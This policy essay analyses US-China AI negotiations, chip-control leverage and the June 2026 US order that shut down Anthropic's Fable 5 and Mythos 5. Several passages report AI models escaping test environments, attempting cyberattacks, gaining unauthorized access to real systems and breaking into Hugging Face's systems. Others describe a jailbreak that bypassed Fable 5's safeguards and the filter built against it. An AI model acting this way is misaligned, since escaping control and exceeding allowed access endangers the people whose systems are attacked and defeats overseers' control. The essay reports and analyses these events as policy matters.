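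These commitments appeared in an American document, on which Beijing did not immediately comment, according to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026). In public, the leaders were further apart. Xi wanted AI to stay under human control. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reports that Trump intended to leave AI regulation "exactly where it is". His trade representative said there were no specific new AI developments.

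In *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the Center for American Progress urged the two governments to discuss slowing frontier development and to define which safety concerns were urgent. Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues, in *AI Safety* (2026), saw little hope of agreement. Campbell, in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal* (2026), thought narrower cooperation on the most dangerous risks was possible.

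#### November 2026, Shenzhen

After meeting Xi on 19 November, Trump told NBC they had agreed that "at least minimum guardrails" on AI would be good, but "didn't get into the definition". The same day he said he opposed strong regulation of AI and would not allow it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day Bessent told CNBC the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In 2024 President Biden and Xi had affirmed in official statements that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version covers more than nuclear weapons but is much less definite, because "involved" could include a person who acts on a computer's advice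 without checking it.

The incident channel is the only one of these safety commitments that a government could start using soon. It would help if the two sides agreed on when to use it, for example by committing to report within a day when a model escapes its developer's control and attacks outside computers. Neither side had to use any leverage to get the channel. That fits the sanctions record, in which modest demands succeed more often, though this demand was about as modest as possible because the channel has no agreed triggers.

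### Threatening trade to win a pacing deal

Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib want Washington to ask for much more. Their October 2026 proposal came after several unreleased models had broken out of their test environments and attempted cyberattacks, which led the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to call for slower frontier development. Goldstein and Salib would threaten to restrict trade to get a deal that binds both countries, because they expect China to refuse to accept permanent second place.

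An example with invented numbers shows why Washington might need to threaten trade restrictions to get Beijing to slow AI development. Suppose Beijing values its position at 50 if both countries race and trade normally, 45 if both slow down, and 30 if both race while Washington restricts trade. Beijing would then race unless it believed that Washington would restrict trade in response. A Chinese government that already feared uncontrolled AI more than losing the race would slow down without the threat.

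#### Would Washington slow down too?

Beijing's answer also depends on whether it expects the United States to keep its side of the deal. Suppose slowing down alone, while American developers continued at full speed, would be worth nothing to China. Accepting is then worth 45 units multiplied by the chance that Washington slows down. That exceeds the 30 units from refusing only if Beijing thinks the chance is above 67%. If Beijing also thinks there is an even chance that Washington is bluffing about trade, refusing is worth 40 units and the required chance rises to 89%.

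Trump's public statements make either figure hard to reach. He says he won't allow strong regulation, so he can threaten China but can't easily persuade it that he would restrain OpenAI or Google. His opposition could also give Beijing an excuse to refuse a deal it would dislike anyway.

Washington can increase the pressure or make cheating less profitable. In the example, a harsher throttle that left China with 20 units would lower the required chance from 67% to 44%. With the original, milder threat, inspectors in American data centres could lower it to 40% if they would catch cheating early enough to leave China with 20 units instead of nothing. Inspections would be politically difficult to accept, but they would not hurt American importers or provoke retaliation.

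#### Would China still be in second place?

The form of the limit matters as much as the threat. A freeze at current capabilities would keep the American lead, and Goldstein and Salib expect China to reject that. A common ceiling on the size of training runs would let China catch up in training size, since Chinese companies own enough chips for a run of 10^26 operations. American developers would still benefit from better algorithms and far more chips to run their models on.

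Washington would therefore have to give up part of its lead in exchange for a common ceiling, and many supporters of chip controls favor them because they protect that lead. The ceiling could rise on a fixed schedule, so that both countries could keep developing AI at a pace that allowed for testing. But a ceiling that rose too quickly would not restrict anyone, and one based only on computation could miss some capable models.

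#### How would China retaliate?

The tariffs of April 2025 are the closest test so far of throttled trade. They reached levels that would have stopped most trade between the two countries, China responded with tariffs and rare-earth controls, and both governments backed down within six weeks. Washington's demands then were about trade, and it might hold out longer if it were trying to prevent a catastrophe. But Beijing has seen Washington back down once and will expect manufacturers and retailers to press it to do so again.

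The courts have also barred the president from using the emergency powers law to impose tariffs. Other laws allow tariffs, but several require an investigation first or limit how high the tariffs can be and how long they can last. The delay for an investigation would give both sides time to stockpile.

In the earlier section's model with retaliation, if China's response did 20 units of harm to the United States, Washington needed a 29% chance of success to break even. Throttling all trade would probably bring a stronger response than restricting one product. If that response did 60 units of harm, the required chance would be 55%, nearly three times the historical success rate against hostile countries. Even if officials used a year to raise the chance of making the right demand from 50% to 90%, they would still need a 40% chance that China would yield.

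Goldstein and Salib are right that a pacing deal has to be mutual, and probably right that China would want some inducement to accept one. But their threat is too large to open with while the United States has no limit of its own to offer. The threat would be more believable if Congress had first passed a law that would restrict American training runs once China accepted the same limit.

### Relax, tighten or make a deal

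The debate in Washington is mostly about whether to loosen or tighten chip controls. Mark MacCarthy, writing for Brookings, argues that the Trump administration's looser policy may be right if superintelligence isn't imminent. If AI spreads gradually, a lead of several months matters little. Sales to China could then fund American research and keep Chinese developers using American software. They would also give Beijing less reason to restrict rare earths. Huang and others add that tighter controls would speed up Chinese self-reliance, a view that Asia Times (2026) found to be the consensus among Chinese commentators. Those commentators have an interest in discouraging controls, but they may still be right.

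Beijing has discouraged companies from buying Nvidia chips, which it would hardly do unless it thought the purchases would hold back Huawei. That is the best evidence for part of this case, but it also defeats the policy, because Washington cannot make China dependent on chips that China won't let its companies buy. Renting out chips has worked better, since Chinese developers want to rent them and Beijing has tolerated it. MacCarthy's policy would therefore be strongest if the United States sold Chinese developers fewer chips outright and steered them towards American cloud companies, which can close their accounts.

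Defenders of tight controls fear, according to Rhodium Group, that AI systems will soon be able to build their own successors, giving the leader an advantage that a rival could not reverse. They also argue on safety grounds that the United States can risk slowing its own developers only if China is slowing down too. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said of the H200 licences, "We are literally handing away our advantage."

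The safety argument for the chip controls works only if Washington uses the extra time. A larger lead would make it safer to delay a dangerous model for testing, but it would not require any company to do so, and the administration that sets the controls opposes such a requirement. Without one, the controls may slow China without reducing the danger from American developers.

Rhodium Group compares the two policies by the ratio of computing power installed in the United States to computing power available to Chinese companies.

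| Policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if Chinese chipmaking grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser, with Chinese developers renting from American cloud companies | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Tighter, with limits on renting, smuggling and H200 sales | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

These projections also give a rough measure of American leverage. If the American total is the same under both policies, tightening would leave Chinese companies with about 42% less computing power in 2027 than they would otherwise have. In 2030 they would have about 71% less if their chipmaking grows slowly and 40% less if it grows quickly. So American leverage over computing power could hold roughly steady or even grow until 2030. The case for acting sooner depends more on improving algorithms, which will let the same computing power produce more dangerous models each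 year.

Rhodium Group thinks Washington will most likely follow a muddled path between the two policies, partly because it fears Chinese retaliation. That path could be the worst for a safety bargain. China would keep investing in its own chips because it expected more restrictions, and it would have no reason to offer concessions because it expected chips to get through despite them.

Mark Beall takes a third position in Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, arguing that the United States is strong enough to make an agreement now. Bessent had named two dangers for the leaders to discuss, the use of AI as a weapon and AI that escapes control. The strongest version of Beall's case is that these dangers threaten both governments, so a deal need not be a concession by one to the other, and that a president known for confronting China can win support for a deal at home more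 easily than one whose opponents call him weak.

Beall also recounts telling a Chinese counterpart in Beijing that Washington and Moscow took more than a decade after the Cuban Missile Crisis to build towards nuclear coordination. The counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." This is only one remark, but it suggests that China may worry about how a rivalry ends even if the agreement is fair. More leverage for Washington does not address that worry and could make it worse.

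Beall is right that the United States has the stronger position in computing power. But China has leverage too, and each government has mostly used its leverage to offset the other's. Having leverage also doesn't mean having a deal to propose, and in Shenzhen the leaders did not define even a minimum guardrail.

### The choice in December 2026

Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The truce expires on 10 January, and data centres that already rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies must have licences by mid-February.

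If Washington wants a safety concession from these talks, those licences are its best offer. Chinese developers want the computing power, and American officials could grant access in small amounts and withdraw it quickly. Unlike another ban on finished chips, the rule is new enough that Chinese companies are unlikely to have replaced the computing power it takes away. This advantage will shrink as they find other providers or move their work to Huawei's chips, so this offer is more urgent than the rest of the bargain.

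The demand should match the size of the offer. Washington could license a Chinese developer to rent a fixed amount of computing capacity if the cloud company reports large training runs and the developer lets an agreed evaluator test its most capable models before release. Washington should require the same reports and tests from American developers, because Beijing would otherwise see the conditions as a way to spy on its companies. If Beijing forbids its companies to accept, Washington can leave the restriction in place and will know that Beijing won't accept even modest terms for now.

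The United States and China should negotiate the affiliates rule separately from AI safety. If Washington brings the rule back in January, China will probably restore its October controls on rare earths, and the two governments will be back where they were in 2025. They could renew both suspensions for a longer period without mentioning AI. Keeping the negotiations separate would reassure Beijing that a dispute over soybeans won't deprive it of computing power it received in exchange for safety commitments.

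Congress could still upset such a deal. Democrats won control of it in November, and bills already before the Senate would let Congress review licences for chip sales to China. Administration officials would need to show congressional leaders the terms before offering them to Beijing. Otherwise Chinese negotiators could reasonably doubt that the licences would last, and demand more while offering less.

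Washington would do best to keep stronger measures, such as a ban on servicing chipmaking machines, for a later demand that both countries limit AI training. Meanwhile, it should decide what limit it would accept and how inspectors would check it. If it waited without preparing, algorithms would improve and the United States would be no closer to a proposal China could accept.

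## The US order against Anthropic's models in June 2026

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic, an American developer, to switch off its two newest models. Within 18 days, Anthropic had made safety commitments of a kind the US government had never publicly sought from the Chinese government.

### From the first warning to the settlement

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of vetted organizations could use it to defend computer systems. A week before the release, President Trump had signed an executive order inviting developers to show the government their most advanced models before releasing them. Taking part was voluntary, and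 Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) notes that the order explicitly barred mandatory licensing.

Relations between the company and the administration were already poor. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that officials had threatened Anthropic with export controls a couple of weeks earlier because they believed a foreign organization with access to Mythos had ties to the Chinese Communist Party. Anthropic cut off the organization's access, although a source close to the company denies that a threat was the reason.

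Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon told Anthropic, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on 11 June. The next day, officials told Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the models. One official said they spent hours trying to persuade the company, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). An Anthropic source recalls a 1 p.m. call that set a 90-minute deadline and gave no details of the threat.

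Anthropic did not withdraw the models, and at 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company to get a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including foreigners living in the United States and its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone.

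Two weeks of talks followed. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to American companies and federal agencies, more than 100 of them according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Fable 5 stayed restricted until 30 June, when Commerce withdrew the whole order. Users got Fable 5 back the next day.

### What each side said about the danger

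David Sacks, a White House adviser, gave the fullest public defence of the order. He claimed that the jailbreak gave users something close to a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to act (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Officials also suspected that a group linked to China had gained access, according to Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*. Anthropic says the White House never raised this suspicion with it.

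Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the jailbreak was narrow and had exposed only minor flaws. It also said that no developer can yet prevent every jailbreak, so applying the same standard to every developer would stop all new releases. It later tested weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that they could reproduce the results Amazon's researchers had obtained.

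Anthropic had a product to protect, but the claim it bases on its tests is specific, and others can check it. If the claim is right, the shutdown denied attackers very little. *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (Maldonado, 2026) adds that restricting an ability people can get elsewhere pushes them towards models that no American official can withdraw. The government's best reply is that the model behind Fable 5's safeguards was far more capable than the ones Anthropic compared it with, and that a small flaw in those safeguards might have led someone to a bigger one.

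### What Anthropic agreed to

According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Lutnick based the withdrawal on three commitments in a letter of 30 June, which Reuters saw. Anthropic would look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or if circumstances changed, and the second condition could cover almost anything.

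Anthropic published a longer list of its own. The checks in the right-hand column are suggestions, and neither side has announced them.

| What Anthropic promised | How someone could check |
|---|---|
| Earlier and wider government access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards | Government testers know when they received each model and how long they had before its release |
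| Prompt notice of serious jailbreaks and misuse | Hard to check, because officials may not know what Anthropic left out; outside researchers' findings would help |
| Staff and computing power for joint research | Anthropic named no amount, so almost any contribution would count |
| Help with a shared, voluntary industry standard | Anyone can see whether a standard appears and who adopts it |

Anthropic also trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The filter also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before, and Fable 5 then passes these to an older model. According to Anthropic, the Commerce Department's testing centre examined the old and new safeguards and found both extremely strong.

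The order mostly expanded access that the government already had. Anthropic had worked with the government on pre-release testing for nearly two years, and it says officials knew about the Fable 5 launch and did not object. The order's new results were the filter and a written understanding that covered future models.

There is little evidence on whether Anthropic has kept its promises. On 30 July it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems, and said it planned an independent review with METR, a group that evaluates AI models. The settlement called for this sort of openness, but a public disclosure doesn't show when officials heard about the incidents or how much they learned. Commerce has not reimposed the controls, perhaps because it is satisfied or perhaps because it doesn't want to repeat the disruption.

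### Would a threat have been enough?

The government first asked Anthropic to "fix it or take it down", but nobody had defined "fixed". Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts that officials wanted safeguards nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible. The government eventually accepted a filter against one technique and a promise to cooperate. If it had asked for those on 12 June, with the evidence in writing, Anthropic might well have agreed.

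A threat had already failed that afternoon, but it was a poor test of whether threats could work, because ninety minutes is barely long enough to read a technical report, let alone retrain a filter. Anthropic had a lot to lose, since it had just filed to go public and investors had valued it at $965 billion. The earlier dispute over the foreign organization also suggests that the company would give way on a specific request, whatever part the threat played.

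The government did have some reason to hurry. Stanciuc (2026), in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*, reports that on 10 June someone publicly claimed to have defeated Fable 5's safeguards. To use invented numbers, suppose a shutdown would do 100 units of harm and a three-day deadline had a 70% chance of making it unnecessary. Setting the deadline is then better unless officials expect more than 70 units of harm from leaving the model available for those three days. If weaker models could do the same things, the harm from three more days was probably small.

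Fable 5 already sent some requests to an older model, so as a middle course Anthropic could have blocked cybersecurity work more broadly for a few days while it built a better filter. Maldonado proposes steps like this, starting with a confidential report to the developer and a deadline for fixing the fault. She points out that the partial release of Mythos 5 showed that narrower remedies were available.

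The harm from the 18 days is hard to estimate. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so few organizations could have come to depend on it, and Anthropic's older models kept working. But some businesses had already built it into their work and had to stop mid-task. Organizations using Mythos 5 to find flaws in their own systems lost a tool that attackers didn't have. Anthropic's prospective investors also learned that an official could shut off the company's best product in an afternoon.

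The order gave the government more leverage over other developers. On 26 June OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government had approved. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) attributes this to administration pressure, and OpenAI complied without an order. A threat against OpenAI in May, before the order, would have carried much less weight. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" (S&P Global, 2026).

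On balance the order worked, but it was a wasteful way to get these commitments. Commerce would probably have gotten most of them with a written demand and a few days' notice, and it could still have sent the letter if Anthropic refused.

### The allies who were not part of the dispute

Like Japan in the soybean embargo, foreign users could do nothing to end the shutdown, because the US government wanted nothing from them. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, quotes a British member of parliament who said that hospitals, companies and researchers in his country had been using Fable 5. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that others can unplug infrastructure they control. Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) notes that the order also undercut the administration's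 programme to sell American AI to allies.

Lifting the controls did not immediately restore access to Mythos 5 for Anthropic's international partners. On 30 June the company was still negotiating with the government over that access, evidently because it wanted approval even though it no longer needed a licence.

Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, expect dependent countries to hedge. They compare frontier AI to GPS. The United States stopped degrading the civilian signal in 2000 but could still deny the service in a crisis. That possibility was enough for Europe to build its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance. They think promises about AI will be even harder to believe, because private companies own the models and answer to shareholders as well as to Washington.

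Few countries can copy the Galileo solution, though. Woodward and Rogoyski put the growth in the price of training a leading model at two to three and a half times a year, and say that two countries control about 90% of the computing power. They recommend a mixture of cheaper protections:

- negotiated guarantees of access to American models
- domestic data centres that can run models someone else has trained
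- openly published models as a fallback
- shared regional capacity, along with spending on skilled people and basic computer security

The fallback is better than it used to be. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a British and American government test of Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July 2026 whose developer planned to publish the weights. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It finished the attack once in ten attempts, while the best American models finished six or seven times. A country that switched to Kimi K3 would lose a lot of capability in cyber defence, and probably less in everyday office work. It would also depend on Beijing to allow the release of later versions, though nobody could take back the copy it already had.

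So far, the evidence that the order has driven foreign customers to other suppliers consists mostly of assertions and warnings. CEPA, a Washington think tank, asserts that European and Asian customers are now looking for less erratic suppliers, and the Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* warns that countries may turn to Chinese AI. Politicians who already wanted a domestic AI industry also had good reason to sound alarmed. A fall in American companies' market share would prove little, because Chinese models are also cheaper. A better test would compare foreign customers with American ones before and after June. If foreign customers began that month to move work to other suppliers faster than American customers did, the order would be a likely cause.

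Hedging by customers may not reduce sales for years. A hospital, for example, can keep paying for Claude while it tests a second model. Washington would discover that customers had become less dependent only when it next tried to use their dependence as leverage.

### Two other ways to press a developer

#### The Pentagon's designation

The administration had already used a different form of leverage against Anthropic. The Pentagon wanted a contract that let it use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic wanted to rule out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. When talks failed, the administration told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and in March 2026 the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. That label, which no American business had received before, barred military contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

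The designation shows that procurement gives the government little leverage over a company with plenty of other customers. Two months later, Anthropic raised $65 billion from investors. In June it was still refusing the terms and fighting the label in court, where dozens of AI scientists supported the company, according to Protect Democracy's *Safeguarding frontier AI labs' guardrails from government overreach*. Rozenshtein calls the designation legally dubious. It also hurt the government. Nextgov reported in June that parts of the National Security Agency had lost access to Mythos 5 amid the dispute.

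The Pentagon was also using its leverage to remove a developer's limits on dangerous uses. Officials who can coerce AI companies can use that power for whatever demands they prefer, so anyone who wants it for safety has to consider what a less careful government would do with it.

The two disputes also interfered with each other. Sacks denied any connection, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic. This is another instance of the assurance dilemma, because a company that expects punishment over one dispute has less reason to concede in another.

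#### The European Union's market

The European Union's powers are slower to use but have clearer rules. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model, restrict its sale in the EU and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It could examine a July 2026 incident in which, as Woodward and Rogoyski describe, models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

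A formal investigation gives a developer a written complaint and time to answer it, neither of which Anthropic had in June. That makes a sensible concession more likely, but an investigation would be far too slow for a jailbreak that criminals were already using. The law may also not cover the problem. Woodward and Rogoyski cite expert comment that existing AI regulation does not apply to models that developers use only internally, and the break-in at Hugging Face began in an internal test.

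Europe's threat to ban a model is less credible than its threat to fine the developer. European politicians spent June complaining that Washington had cut off their hospitals and companies, and a ban from Brussels would cut off the same users. A fine would mainly hurt the developer. The Commission could therefore get more by reserving the ban for an extreme case and using the prospect of a fine to get developers to report and accept outside testing.

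### Why leverage at home wears out differently

When Washington restricts chips, China can pay Huawei to make more, but Anthropic has no comparable substitute for the US government's permission. It is based in San Francisco and gets its computing power mainly from American companies. If it moved abroad, it would still need American chips, which Washington also controls. Leverage over a domestic company should therefore last much longer than leverage over a rival state, provided the law supports it.

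The order's legal basis was disputed. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. In three published opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had also said that using cloud software remotely is not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Rozenshtein thinks the legal framework was at least plausible, while Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". A judge could end this kind of leverage with one ruling, whereas chip leverage fades over years as factories open. Congress could also restore the legal authority with a vote, but it could not restore China's dependence on Nvidia that way.

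A domestic company can adapt in ways that make the next order easier to issue. If Anthropic develops a way to check its users' nationality, Commerce could cut off foreigners without cutting off Americans. The threat of another order would be more believable, because carrying it out would anger fewer voters. Such an order would also hurt Anthropic less, and users from allied countries would bear nearly all the harm.

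The government's bigger loss at home may be information. It can watch Chinese data centres only from outside, but American developers tell it about their models and their mistakes. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned in Nolan's article that the order could discourage that openness. Amazon's researchers reported a flaw, which led to the worldwide shutdown of a product their company had invested in. The next team that finds a flaw may hesitate to report it. Most safety concessions from a developer consist of testing and reporting, so an order that makes companies more secretive undermines the concessions it is meant to obtain.

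Washington also harms itself more when it coerces its own companies. Rozenshtein notes that a long ban could have shaken confidence in the whole American AI industry, which gave officials a reason to settle quickly. A developer that understood this could hold out for a few weeks if its customers and investors were patient. A cut-off like this therefore works better for modest demands that a company can meet in days than for a lasting limit on training, which would need a law that also bound the company's competitors.

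A law could also define in advance what the government is asking for. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to rate jailbreaks by how much ability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help, and how easy they are to use and to find. Congress could require developers to fix any jailbreak rated above a certain level within a set number of hours, and allow a shutdown only if they failed. Days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a power to block dangerous releases, with protection against arbitrary decisions. Kessler told Congress he did not think more regulation meant more national security.
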